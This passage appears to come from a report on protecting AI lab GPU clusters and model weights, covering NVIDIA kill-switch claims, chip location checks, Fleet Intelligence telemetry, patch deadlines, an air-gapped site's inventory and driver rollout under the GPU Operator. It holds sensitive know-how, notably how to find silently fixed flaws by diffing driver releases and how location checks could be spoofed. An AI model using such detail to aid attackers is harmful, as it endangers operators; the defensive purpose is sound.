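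NVIDIA replied in August with a post in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post denies that NVIDIA's GPUs have any such controls and argues that they should not, because hidden controls would weaken the security of hospitals, air traffic systems and other users. NVIDIA aimed it partly at politicians in Washington who wanted hardware that could report its location or be switched off, and called such features a gift to hackers.

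Neither the accusation nor the denial came with evidence an outsider could test, and the firmware that might show which is right is closed source. NVIDIA's argument about concentrated control has some merit, but it also applies to the firmware key NVIDIA already holds.

The operator, or an intruder who gets onto the host, has to install a malicious update, whereas a remote kill switch needs an outside signal to reach the GPU. A cluster with no internet connection would therefore be hard to disable with such a switch. Being offline would not protect it from hidden code that acts on a certain date or input.

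### The US proposals for location checks

The main proposal in the US Congress is the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025 to stop people from smuggling advanced chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site inspections.

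Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. For a frontier lab, the choice of mechanism matters more, because a firmware check, unlike an inspection, would add closed code to the GPU at the most trusted level. The bill covers only chips outside the United States, but NVIDIA might put the same firmware in all its chips to avoid maintaining two versions.

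The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but his is the only account of that conversation. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review.

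In November, legislators were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill, and they had not decided by early December. On November 30 the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said the defense bill should include restrictions to keep advanced technology from China, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

### NVIDIA's own monitoring software

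While Congress debated a requirement, NVIDIA built a tool that could serve a similar purpose. In December 2025 it announced monitoring software for large groups of GPUs, now called Fleet Intelligence, and described it as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. According to Converge Digest, NVIDIA said the software was read-only, could not change GPU settings, and had no kill switch or hardware tracking.

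An agent program on each host collects measurements from the GPUs and sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a near-real-time view of every enrolled host, with an inventory and checks on health and integrity. The agent's source is public under the Apache 2.0 license. pkg.go.dev's *fleet intelligence agent* lists separate components for enrollment, GPU attestation, and sending data from a local database to a central address.

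On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud providers that mainly rent out GPUs, would have to use its location verification tool. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. By then it covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, a small fraction of those at the leading AI developers alone. NVIDIA gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

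EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates a GPU's location partly from communication delay. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a GPU that answers a server after one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometers away. Relaying the signal can make a GPU seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The answer must also include proof of which GPU sent it, or a smuggler could leave another machine at the approved site to respond.

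Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. A signal travels 20 miles and back in only a third of a millisecond, so small delays in network equipment matter. That accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably tell Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

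NVIDIA's new requirement does not strictly contradict its 2025 denial. The cloud provider knows the agent is there and can remove it, which would not be true of a hidden control in the chip. But NVIDIA introduced the tool as optional and made it mandatory for some customers within a year. Other customers may have a strong incentive to accept it. An executive at a company that sells NVIDIA servers in Southeast Asia told Martin (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026) that his firm would install it if that helped get its customers approved.

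A lab that rents GPUs abroad should therefore ask whether its provider runs the agent. The data listed in NVIDIA's announcement include power use, utilization, memory bandwidth and the state of the connections between GPUs. Even without access to the weights, someone with these data could probably tell when a large training run started, how many GPUs it used and when it failed. NVIDIA's cloud is also a target because it holds such records for many customers.

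The lab can read the agent's source to confirm that it only collects data, and can build the agent from that source, but the lab cannot inspect NVIDIA's cloud service. The agent also needs an outbound connection, which a locked-down cluster does not have. An operator who makes an exception should restrict the connection to NVIDIA's published addresses and log the traffic.

### What a lab can verify and what it must trust

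An attacker who wanted to reach a single lab might give only that lab a special version of a driver. The lab can check for this with very little effort by downloading the same release from two unrelated networks, without identifying itself, and comparing the hashes. It can also compare them with those of another developer's copy. A match would not rule out malicious code in the copy everybody received, but an attacker who sends the same code to everybody gives many more people a chance to find it.

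A lab can test cuBLAS, one of the CUDA libraries, by running sample calculations and comparing the results with those from independent code, allowing for rounding. This would catch a library that always gives wrong answers, like the altered one in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, but not one that misbehaves only on a rare input. NVIDIA also publishes the source of CUTLASS, a collection of matrix multiplication routines that can replace parts of cuBLAS. A lab using CUTLASS would still rely on NVIDIA's user-mode driver and the final stage of its compiler, which are both closed.

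| Question | What a lab can check | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Did NVIDIA release this file? | Signatures and hashes, over more than one network | NVIDIA's control of its keys and website |
| Does the kernel driver match the published source? | It can build and sign the modules itself | Its own compiler, build machine and signing key |
| Do the CUDA libraries behave correctly? | Sample results and outbound traffic | NVIDIA, for every input the lab has not tried |
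| Is the firmware harmless? | Its version and signature, with help from attestation | NVIDIA, which supplies the firmware, the key and the expected measurements |
| Could someone track or disable the GPUs? | Which outside connections the hosts have, and whether an agent is installed | That no hidden trigger exists in the firmware or the chip |

A developer with chips from several vendors can also run the same trained model on NVIDIA GPUs and on TPUs or Trainium, and investigate any differences in the outputs that are too large for rounding to explain. NVIDIA's software and firmware play no part in the calculation on the other chips, so this is one of the few tests of the closed code that doesn't require trusting NVIDIA. It can reveal tampering with results during inference, but it would miss a library that copied the weights without changing the outputs.

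## Deciding how soon a fix must be installed

A lab has to install NVIDIA's releases even if it cannot rule out malicious code in them, because the versions it already runs have known flaws. Installing an update quickly closes those flaws sooner, but it also puts new privileged code on every host before many people outside NVIDIA have examined it. A host that runs code from outside the lab next to valuable weights needs a fix within days of its release, while a host that runs only reviewed jobs can usually wait for planned maintenance.

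### What else an update changes

Linux driver 615.71.09, released on September 9, 2026, contains fixes from the September bulletin. According to UbuntuHandbook's *NVIDIA 615.71.09 Released with Better Windows Gaming on Linux* (2026), it also added graphics extensions, support for cgroups in memory management, and a kernel-module setting that may reduce idle power. Installing the fixes on a training cluster also installs the code for these features, most of which the cluster has little use for.

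An update can introduce new flaws. Version 1.17.5 of the container toolkit, for example, added the hook that became the main route for exploiting CVE-2025-23266. Updating promptly can also leave operators thinking they are protected when they aren't, as the incomplete 2024 fix did.

Putting off a driver update can delay fixes for other bugs as well as security flaws. According to UbuntuHandbook, the September release also fixed a bug that made some complex CUDA programs run incorrectly.

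Delaying an update helps only if someone uses the time to look for problems. In two weeks a lab can run its own tests, and other customers may report crashes. Hardly anyone would find deliberately hidden code in that time, especially in closed firmware. A delay therefore protects fairly well against ordinary bugs but poorly against a compromised vendor. While a lab waits, any published flaw that the update fixes becomes more dangerous as more people study it. For most labs, this favors updating within weeks rather than months. No update schedule is enough to protect against the attacker in the SL5 threat model.

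NVIDIA releases about two driver updates a month on average, according to Ubuntu's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Updates*. Few clusters could restart that often, so a lab needs a way to pick the releases worth restarting for. Choosing the right driver branch partly solves this problem.

### Driver branches in late 2026

NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* describes three types of driver branch for data center GPUs. A New Feature Branch is for early adopters, and NVIDIA promises no period of support for it. A Production Branch gets quarterly bug fixes and security updates for up to a year. A Long Term Support Branch lasts three years, but its critical security updates come "on a reasonable effort basis".

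| Branch | Type | End of support |
|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long Term Support | June 2026 |
| R580 | Long Term Support | June 2028 |
| R595 | Production | March 2027 |
| R610 | New Feature | August 2026 |
| R615 | New Feature | No date given |

The dates come from NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*, which does not yet list R615. Of these five branches, only R580 and R595 were still due to receive fixes in December 2026, and R595 had less than four months of support left. R580 is the better choice for operators who want few changes to their cluster. But according to its comparison of the branch types, NVIDIA promises quarterly releases for only one year, even on a Long Term Support Branch. R580 is past its first year, so its fixes may arrive less regularly.

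A driver labeled "data center driver" on a download page may not get long support. TousLesDrivers.com's *Drivers NVIDIA Data Center Driver 615.71.09* shows that NVIDIA also used that name for 615.71.09, a release in the R615 branch. Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 615.78.08 Linux Driver Brings Vulkan Latency, Wayland Fixes* (2026) reports that R615 got another release, 615.78.08, in October. But an operator on R615 should expect to move to a new branch every few months.

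When a driver branch loses support, warnings about its remaining flaws tend to stop. GCVE (2025), for example, lists R575 as affected by CVE-2025-23277, a kernel driver flaw published in August 2025. Two months later, according to heise online, NVIDIA fixed another set of flaws in R535, R570 and R580 but released no update for R575. R575 is probably missing from the May 2026 records because NVIDIA stopped maintaining it in the autumn of 2025, not because it became safe.

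R590 is in a similar position. A maintainer of the Solus Linux distribution wrote in *nvidia driver vulnerabilities* that the distribution's optional 590.48.01 driver was "not covered" by NVIDIA's bulletin "but could be affected". The UAE Cyber Security Council, however, lists R590 among the affected branches. An operator who finds a branch missing from a bulletin should check its end-of-support date before deciding whether the branch is affected.

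### Weeks between the fix and the bulletin

NVIDIA usually releases a fix before it announces the flaw:

| Fixed release | Release date | Bulletin or disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux driver 580.95.05 | October 1, 2025 | October 9, 2025 | 8 days |
| Linux drivers 595.71.05 and 580.159.03; Windows driver 596.36 | April 28, 2026 | May 19, 2026 | 21 days |
| Container toolkit 1.19.1 | About May 22, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | About 40 days |
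| Linux driver 615.71.09 | September 9, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | 21 days |

NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026) gives the same date for the Linux and Windows drivers, so the delay in May applied to clusters as much as to gaming computers. Many operators learned of the flaws even later. According to *Security Bulletin*, the individual CVE records came out on May 26, a week after the bulletin and four weeks after the fix. A scanner that relies on those records could not have flagged the flaws before then.

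During the delay, release notes give little help. UbuntuHandbook's list of changes in 615.71.09 mentions no security fixes, and neither does the list for toolkit 1.19.1. Experienced users sometimes guess from the wording. In August 2025, NVIDIA described driver 570.181 only as "Minor bug fixes and improvements", and GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA 580.76.05 released for Linux as the new recommended stable driver* (2025) took the vague description as a sign that NVIDIA would soon reveal more security flaws.

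Driver branches can also receive fixes at different times. Version 582.78, the R580 Windows driver with the September fixes, came out around October 1, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026). That was three weeks after the R615 driver for Linux. If the two branches shared a flaw, an attacker could have studied the R615 fix before Windows users on R580 had one to install. An operator should check whether the September Linux releases had the same gap, because such a delay would be a drawback of staying on the older branch.

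### Finding a fix in published source

A skilled reader does not need the bulletin, because NVIDIA publishes the source of the open kernel modules along with its drivers. For example, the source of release 595.80 was on GitHub the day the driver came out, according to Penguin Pulse's *NVIDIA Releases Linux Display Driver 595.80 as Current Stable Update* (2026).

Someone looking for fixes in a release compares it with the previous one, ignores new features and cosmetic edits, and looks for typical fixes such as a new length check or lock. NVIDIA tends to fix several branches at once, which makes the search easier. A long-term branch gets few new features, so a fix there has less unrelated code around it. A change that appears in R595, R580 and R535 is also more likely to be a fix than one that appears only in the newest branch. Fixes in the container toolkit are even easier to find, because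 the notes for 1.19.1 list only seven changes and an unexplained edit would stand out.

After finding the fix, an attacker still has to learn how an ordinary program can reach the faulty code and then turn the flaw into control of the kernel, which may take longer than three weeks. The method also reveals little about flaws in closed firmware.

There are good reasons for NVIDIA's approach, a form of coordinated disclosure in which researchers report a flaw privately and the vendor withholds the details until customers can protect themselves. A bulletin on September 9 would have revealed the flaws to every attacker, including those who can't read kernel code, before the older Windows branch had its fix. Linux distributions and cloud providers also need time to build and test their own packages. Amazon released its fixed toolkit package almost three weeks after CVE-2026-24260 was disclosed.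 A single bulletin every few months is also easier to plan for than a stream of separate warnings.

But this secrecy works only against people who do not compare releases. The most capable attackers probably compare every one, so they can learn of a flaw as soon as the fixed release is out, while ordinary operators wait for the bulletin. NVIDIA could narrow the gap by releasing all branches on the same day and by marking a release as containing security fixes without describing them. The mark would draw some extra attackers to the source code, but it would also give thousands of operators a reason to update.

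Until then, a lab has two ways to avoid depending on the bulletin. If its staff can read kernel code, they can compare releases and treat a suspicious change as a security fix. Otherwise, the lab can plan to install every quarterly release on its branch, since NVIDIA describes these as bug and security releases.

### Four questions for each machine

The advisories on NVIDIA's driver flaws don't give a deadline in days. OSG recommends updating "as soon as operationally feasible", and the UAE council says "immediately". A severity score is the same for every machine that has the flaw, so it isn't enough to set a deadline for a particular machine. An operator can set a more useful deadline by answering four questions about each machine.

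1. **Who can run code on it?** This includes people with accounts, AI agents, and the authors of any image or package that nobody at the lab has reviewed. For a local flaw in the kernel driver, these are the possible attackers.
2. **What weights are there?** The answer should cover checkpoints the machine can read over the network and passwords that open other machines, as well as weights in its own memory.
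3. **Does another isolation layer hold?** The layer must not depend on the faulty component. For a kernel driver flaw, that rules out plain containers, and the lab should not count on gVisor's filter either. A virtual machine with a whole GPU counts only for weights outside it.
4. **Is the flaw or its fix public?** A fix is public from the day NVIDIA releases it in any branch. The deadline should therefore run from that day, not from the date of the bulletin. If attack code is public, the lab has less time.

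The deadlines below are rough judgments. A lab should shorten them if its machines are unusually exposed and lengthen them if it can show that an update would do more harm than the flaw it fixes.

| Answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Attack code is public, and people or agents the lab does not trust can run code near weights | Stop their jobs the same day and update within about two days |
| The fix is public, untrusted code can run near weights, and no other layer holds | About a week after the fix is released |
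| The fix is public, but only reviewed jobs run there, or another layer separates untrusted code from the weights | The next planned maintenance, within about a month |
| Another layer holds, and the machine has no weights or useful passwords | The regular quarterly update |

Under this scheme, a single lab would have had several deadlines for fixing CVE-2026-24187. A shared research server that runs plain containers and can read checkpoints would have needed the fix by about May 5, two weeks before NVIDIA published the bulletin, so a lab that waited for the bulletin would have missed the deadline. Hosts reserved for one training run with reviewed code could have waited until late May. A pool of disposable virtual machines for agents could have waited even longer, provided it held nothing valuable.

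Pausing a 10,000-GPU training run for two hours to install an update wastes 20,000 GPU-hours, plus any work since the last checkpoint. If the run uses only reviewed code on dedicated hosts, the lab can wait for a convenient checkpoint. If researchers can also log in to those hosts, removing their access may be less disruptive than restarting early, and it also helps against flaws nobody has reported yet.

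Sometimes a flaw is public and no fix exists, as with the exploit that Chaotic Eclipse published in September. The lab then has to reduce its exposure in other ways, for instance by moving outside code to machines that don't hold model weights.

### An air-gapped site with 55 GPUs

The company that asked on NVIDIA's developer forum whether it had to patch CVE-2026-24187 had reason to ask, because its financial customer's network is air-gapped and every driver update has to go through an offline transfer and a change-control process. The company had no NVIDIA enterprise support license, and Dell, which made the servers, had referred it to NVIDIA.

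An air gap blocks remote entry, but anyone who can already run code inside the site can still exploit CVE-2026-24187. The air gap makes theft harder, because an intruder with root would need removable media or some other route to get data out. But the intruder could still read other users' data, alter a model or erase logs. The site should therefore patch. The company would have to settle with its customer whether a regulator or contract also requires it.

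*NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)* lists 11 servers with 55 GPUs:

| Driver | Servers and GPUs | After the May bulletin | After the September bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580.173.02 | 3 servers: 8 A100, 4 L40S, 8 H100 SXM | Fixed | Supported branch; compare with the R580 version in the bulletin |
| 580.65.06 | 3 servers: 3 L4 | Vulnerable; needs 580.159.03 or later | Vulnerable; needs the same R580 release as the row above |
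| 535.261.03 | 3 servers: 24 A100 | Vulnerable; needs 535.309.01 or later | Branch out of support since June; move to R580 |
| 535.129.03 | 1 server: 4 L40S | Vulnerable; needs 535.309.01 or later | Branch out of support since June; move to R580 |
| 575.57.08 | 1 server: 4 H100 NVL | No fix listed; treat as vulnerable and move to R580 | Same |

After the May bulletin, three servers with 20 GPUs were fixed for this flaw, seven with 31 GPUs were vulnerable, and one with four GPUs had no listed fix. The same releases fixed other flaws in the bulletin. For example, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24197* lists the same version numbers, so the company did not have to sort its servers again for that flaw.

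Even the three good servers may lack the fixes in the September bulletin. Version 580.173.02 is newer than 580.167.08, which NVIDIA's *Version 580.167.08(Linux)* (2026) dates to June 15, but being newer does not show that it contains the September fixes. HardverFokusz.hu names only one fixed Linux version, 615.71.09, and notes that there are others. The company should look up the first fixed R580 version in the bulletin itself and treat all 11 servers as vulnerable until it has checked them against it.

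The other eight servers had a more urgent problem before May. Their drivers are all older than the October 2025 updates, which heise online lists as 535.274.02 for R535 and 580.95.05 for R580. Those updates fixed the use-after-free that Quarkslab publicly explained that month. Under the fourth question, that flaw was more urgent than CVE-2026-24187, for which nobody had published an exploit. The three L4 servers were also running a version that NVIDIA labels a beta release in its change list, as reproduced by GamingOnLinux.

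Since each transfer is slow, the company should bring in one R580 release with the September fixes and install it on every server. Moving the four R535 servers to 535.309.01 first would use a change-control cycle and leave them on an unsupported branch. R580 has support until June 2028, whereas R595 would need replacing after March 2027. The eight older servers should be updated first, starting with those where the most people can run code. The inventory does not show who has accounts, so only the company can decide that order.

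The company also published every server's hardware and driver version on an open forum. It did not name its customer, but anyone who identified the customer would know which machines to attack and which flaws to use. The public CVE record already listed the first fixed versions, so the company could have checked most of its inventory against them without posting it.

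## Moving a driver update into a locked-down cluster

A locked-down cluster cannot download anything. Once a lab has chosen a release, its staff must therefore collect every file the update needs, carry the files inside and install them on the hosts in an order that keeps the cluster working.

Before a machine's GPU driver can be replaced, every GPU job on it has to stop, along with the tools that monitor the GPUs, because Linux cannot unload the driver's kernel modules while any program is using them. If the machine is part of a synchronous training job, stopping it also stops thousands of other machines. Most Linux packages are easier to update because running programs keep using the old files until they are restarted, and each machine can update on its own schedule. A new driver must also be compatible with the machine's kernel and with the libraries that use the driver.

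Many clusters use Kubernetes, which assigns containers to machines, called nodes, and runs them in groups called pods. NVIDIA's GPU Operator automates much of the update on these clusters. According to NVIDIA, a default installation runs the driver, the container toolkit, and monitoring and management tools as pods on every GPU node. The Operator updates only drivers it installed this way. If staff installed the driver directly on the hosts, they have to update it with their own tools.

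### Collecting a matching set

| Component | What it has to match |
|---|---|
| Kernel driver, GSP firmware and user-mode driver libraries | One another; all must come from the same release |
| Kernel headers and compiler, or a precompiled driver image | The exact kernel on the hosts |
| Fabric Manager, on servers with NVSwitch | The driver version |
| CUDA compatibility package, if jobs need it | The CUDA version in the job's image, and the driver |
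| Container toolkit | Its packages must all have the same version |
| GPU Operator chart (its installation files) and images | The component list for that Operator release |
| Network adapter driver | The kernel |

A lab can start from a combination of software versions that a cloud provider has already put together and published. AWS's *Release Notes Archive* describes a machine image from December 2024 with the driver and Fabric Manager both at version 560.35.03. A newer image, AWS's *Deep Learning Base OSS Nvidia Driver GPU AMI (Ubuntu 26.04) 20260807* (2026), combines kernel 7.0.0-1010-aws with driver 595.91.07, CUDA 13.3 and toolkit 1.19.1.

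The Operator has its own component list. According to NVIDIA, release 26.7.0 includes driver 595.91.07 and toolkit 1.20.0, and 26.7.1 added support for driver 615.71.09. Staff should set the driver version explicitly instead of accepting the default. In the notes for Operator 25.3.1, for example, NVIDIA lists 570.172.08 as the default driver but recommends 580.65.06, which its change list labels a beta.

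The examples in the documentation also go out of date. NVIDIA's air-gapped installation guide for Operator 25.3 uses driver 580.82.07 in its commands. That release is older than 580.159.03, the first in its branch to fix CVE-2026-24187, so a team that copied the commands unchanged would install a vulnerable driver.

Missing images are a common hazard, because a pod can't start if its image is not in the cluster. NVIDIA publishes a list of images for each release, but until 26.7.1 the list left out images needed only by one installation method, which is used mainly on Red Hat's OpenShift. An image can also be for the wrong processor. GB200 servers have Arm CPUs, and a download made on an ordinary x86 workstation usually fetches only the x86 version. NVIDIA made a related mistake in one of its own installation bundles, so a component failed to start on Arm nodes until release 26.7.2.

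### Carrying it across the boundary

The air-gapped guide requires a private image registry inside the cluster. Unless the lab uses precompiled drivers, the cluster also needs a local copy of the Linux packages that the driver container downloads during installation. A careful transfer has four steps:

1. A connected machine outside the cluster downloads the set. Staff check its signatures and hashes and write a list of every file with its hash.
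2. They copy everything to an archive on a portable disk. In highly restricted sites, a security team reviews the disk before it goes in, according to a guide to disconnected installation by NVIDIA.
3. Someone inside compares the files with the list, which should arrive by a separate route, and loads the images into the private registry.
4. The cluster fetches images only from that registry. On OpenShift, staff first disable the default online sources, as NVIDIA's *Deploy GPU Operators in a disconnected or airgapped environment* explains.

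Some installations described as air-gapped are not fully isolated. IBM's *Installing the NVIDIA GPU Operator* tells users to set up a jump host with access to both the internet and the internal network. Anyone who takes over the jump host has a route into the cluster and a way to get stolen weights out. A lab that needs a stronger boundary should use hardware that passes data in one direction only, or carry disks by hand.

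A disk large enough to hold the update may also be large enough to carry a model out, so disks that go into the cluster should not leave. Staff can destroy them or keep them inside for later transfers.

In NVIDIA's guide, the sample CentOS Linux configuration for the local package mirror sets `gpgcheck=0`, which turns off signature checks, and downloads packages over unencrypted HTTP. An intruder who controlled the mirror could substitute any package, including the compiler that builds the kernel driver. Staff should change the setting to `gpgcheck=1` and install the distribution's public key.

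### Matching the kernel and signing the modules

According to Red Hat, the Operator by default builds the driver's modules inside the cluster for the exact kernel each node runs. Every node then needs a compiler and kernel headers, and the nodes all compile at once during a large update.

Precompiled driver containers avoid both problems. In Red Hat's test, they cut the time to prepare a new node by about half, or two to three minutes. The greater benefit for a locked-down cluster is that nodes no longer have to download Linux packages, so the local mirror is unnecessary.

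The name of a precompiled driver image may not show the exact driver release. NVIDIA's *Precompiled Driver Containers* gives the example `525-5.15.0-69-generic-ubuntu22.04`, which includes only the driver branch, kernel and operating system. An image labeled "580" could therefore hold a version from before or after a security fix, so staff need to check the version inside the image and then refer to the image by its digest.

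NVIDIA builds the images for five Ubuntu kernel variants and only for its most recent long-term driver branch. The images don't support vGPU or GPUDirect Storage. The guide limits them to x86 servers with Ubuntu 22.04, although later Operator releases added SUSE. For GB200 and GB300 racks, Canonical (2025) recommended Ubuntu 24.04, a special NVIDIA kernel and the open R580 driver. A lab with those racks would probably have to build its own images, for which NVIDIA offers only limited support.

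A build machine normally needs internet access to download packages, so the lab can either build outside and carry in the result, or build inside from its mirror. Building inside takes longer to set up, but the lab can sign the modules during the build without taking its private key outside. If the lab signs modules that someone else built, it has to make a new image afterward, because adding a signature changes the digest.

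Driver containers for network adapters may need the same treatment. According to NVIDIA's *Platform Support*, the precompiled containers for its DOCA-OFED network driver are currently unsigned. A host that accepts only signed modules would refuse to load the driver and could lose its fast connection to the rest of the cluster.

The lab should turn off automatic kernel updates. If a node restarts into a new kernel and the registry has no matching driver image, the node's GPUs will be unavailable until someone brings that image into the cluster. The lab should bring in kernel and driver updates together and test them as a pair.

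### Testing on a few nodes

A lab should first install the set on a small group of nodes that resembles the rest of the cluster. The group needs more than one node because a training job also depends on traffic between nodes. From Operator 26.7.0 onward, staff can give a group of nodes its own driver version and update policy. They can also label nodes to exclude them from an update.

Basic tests should confirm that every GPU is visible, that containers start, and that a short training job produces nearly the same results as before. Operators should count the GPUs again after several hours of work. Alibaba Cloud warns that on one of its server types, drivers older than 570.153.02 often cause GPUs to disconnect. `nvidia-smi` then shows fewer GPUs than the machine contains, or none.

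Tests should also include administrative tasks. On H100 nodes, moving from driver 595.91.07 to 615.71.09 without a reboot or GPU reset can prevent later changes to MIG, the feature that divides a GPU. A test that only ran a training job would miss this fault, and staff might not discover it until they tried to change MIG weeks later.

### Draining jobs and replacing the driver

To start an update, staff change the driver version in the Operator's settings. NVIDIA's *GPU Driver Upgrades* describes what the Operator then does on each node:

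1. It cordons the node, which means that Kubernetes sends no new pods there.
2. It waits for any jobs that staff have told it to wait for.
3. It deletes the remaining pods that use a GPU.
4. It restarts the driver pod, which unloads the old modules and loads the new ones.
5. It runs validation tests and, if they pass, makes the node available again.

The Operator's defaults suit small services better than training. Unless staff specify which jobs to wait for, the Operator starts deleting pods without waiting, and does so by force after five minutes. Deleting one pod from a synchronous training job stops the whole job and loses the work since its last checkpoint. Updates are also automatic by default, so changing one line of settings can start the process immediately. Staff should pause automatic updates, save a checkpoint, and stop the job themselves before letting the Operator continue.

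A pod with a temporary local folder can block an update, because the Operator won't delete it without staff permission. Training jobs often use such a folder for shared memory.

Until release 26.7.0, an Operator update that changed only a descriptive label on the driver pod evicted running GPU jobs and drained the node. The Operator now compares the old and new driver settings and, if they are the same, restarts the pod without removing the jobs.

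Reloading the modules is faster than rebooting, but a reboot is safer when time allows. It clears old state from the GPUs, which avoids the MIG fault on the H100. It also confirms that the host can start with the new modules and that Secure Boot accepts them. Otherwise the lab might not discover a problem with either until a power failure restarted many hosts together.

On B200 and B300 servers, the GPU driver pod has to stop before a containerized network driver can update. This is because the GPU driver container starts a service that manages NVLink connections and keeps one of the network modules in use. NVIDIA's preferred solution is to install the network driver on the host or use the one that comes with the operating system.

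Health monitoring can also interfere with a driver update. NVIDIA's NVSentinel monitors GPUs through DCGM, NVIDIA's GPU management software, which becomes unavailable during the update. As NVIDIA's *Runbook* explains, NVSentinel then marks the node as unhealthy and cordons it. When many nodes update in parallel, this can trip a safety limit and leave them cordoned, according to NVIDIA's *Driver Upgrades*. Staff should turn NVSentinel off on those nodes before the update and on again afterward.

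Before returning a node to work, staff should check which driver version the kernel has loaded and compare the hashes of the modules and firmware files with the list from the transfer.

### A hypothetical cluster of 4,000 nodes

Suppose a lab has 4,000 nodes with eight GPUs each. It updates 5 percent of the nodes at a time, and each takes 45 minutes, including the reboot and tests.

- 5 percent of 4,000 nodes is 200, so the lab needs 20 waves.
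- 20 waves of 45 minutes take 15 hours.
- 4,000 nodes × 8 GPUs × 0.75 hours is 24,000 GPU-hours out of service.

Smaller waves would make the update take longer, but the total loss would still be 24,000 GPU-hours because each GPU is out of service for 45 minutes regardless of wave size. For an inference fleet or a cluster with many small jobs, this downtime accounts for most of the lost computing time. The other 95 percent of the nodes keep working during each wave, and staff can stop after the first wave if something is wrong.

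The lab loses more GPU time if a single synchronous job runs across all 4,000 nodes. If the job can't run with fewer nodes and has to stop for the full 15 hours, all 32,000 GPUs sit idle and the lab loses 480,000 GPU-hours. If the job can run on 3,800 nodes, it still has to restart whenever the group of missing nodes changes. Assuming each restart takes 15 minutes, 20 restarts would waste 152,000 GPU-hours, in addition to the 24,000 lost to the update.

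The alternative is to stop the job at a checkpoint and update every node together:

| Method | Time | GPU-hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Waves, with small independent jobs | 15 hours | 24,000 |
| Waves, with one job that runs on 3,800 nodes | 15 hours, plus restarts | About 176,000 |
| Waves, with one job stopped throughout | 15 hours | 480,000 |
| All nodes at a checkpoint, including one restart | 1 hour | 32,000 |

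Updating at a checkpoint is by far the least disruptive method for one large job, but a bad update reaches every node before anyone notices. Testing the update on a small group of nodes first reduces this risk. Some nodes will probably fail to restart even if the driver is sound. If 1 percent of a 4,000-node job failed, the job would be 40 nodes short, so the lab needs 40 spares or a job that can run with fewer nodes.

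Downloads could also take longer than the update itself. NVIDIA's documentation lists the driver image at 689 MB in 2023. If all 4,000 nodes fetched an image of that size, they would transfer about 2.8 terabytes. This would take at least 37 minutes from a registry with a 10-gigabit connection, or nearly four minutes with a 100-gigabit connection. Copying the image to each node in advance keeps this delay out of the outage.

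By default, the Operator updates one node at a time. Updating this cluster would take 3,000 hours, or 125 days, and the next quarterly release would arrive before the update finished. Staff would have to raise the number of parallel updates to 200 and lower the share of nodes that may be unavailable from 25 to 5 percent.

Nodes that are already out of service count toward that limit. With 40 nodes under repair, only 160 could update at once, and the update would take 25 waves, or nearly 19 hours. With 200 under repair, it would not progress.

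### Keeping a way back

NVIDIA's upgrade guide describes how to retry a failed update but not how to undo one. Staff should be able to return to the old driver by setting the old version number, after which the Operator repeats the same process. This works only if the old images are still in the private registry. A lab should keep the complete previous set, including the matching toolkit and Fabric Manager, until the new set has run the lab's normal jobs for a few weeks.

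Module signing complicates rollback because staff can't load the old driver once they have retired the key that signed it. The lab should keep the old key on the hosts while it tests the update, and remove the key once it is confident in the new driver.

Rolling the driver back too far can cause new problems, as the disconnecting GPUs at Alibaba Cloud show. A rollback restores the old GSP firmware along with the driver files, but it doesn't reverse firmware updates written permanently to a network adapter or motherboard.

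The lab should also keep a training checkpoint from before the update. A faulty driver might produce wrong results without crashing, and restoring the old driver would not repair a model that had trained for two days with the faulty one.

Rolling back to the old driver brings back its known flaws. While that driver is in use, the lab should restrict who can run code on the nodes and set a date to retry the update.

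### When a security fix breaks jobs

In Toolkit 1.17.4, the February 2025 release that fixed the second container escape, NVIDIA deliberately stopped mounting CUDA compatibility libraries from container images. This broke some jobs because programs that relied on those mounts could no longer find the libraries, although the files were still in the image.

AWS put version 1.17.4 into one of its machine images on February 17, 2025. It told users to add the libraries' location to `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`, which lists where a program should look for libraries. Users who missed the notice could have seen a previously working job fail after the update, even though their own code hadn't changed.

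The quickest fix was the setting that restores the old mounts, but it also restores the vulnerability. An engineer trying to restart an expensive training run might well choose it. So that nobody has to make that choice under pressure, staff should search the lab's images for compatibility libraries before such an update and change the variable in advance. In a locked-down cluster, they should also bring in the release notes, since nobody inside can look them up.

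Version 1.17.7 of the container toolkit broke jobs by accident. Some jobs failed on Slurm clusters that use Enroot, and others failed because staff had held back two of the toolkit's four packages while the other two updated. NVIDIA advised affected users to keep all four at version 1.17.6 until the next release.

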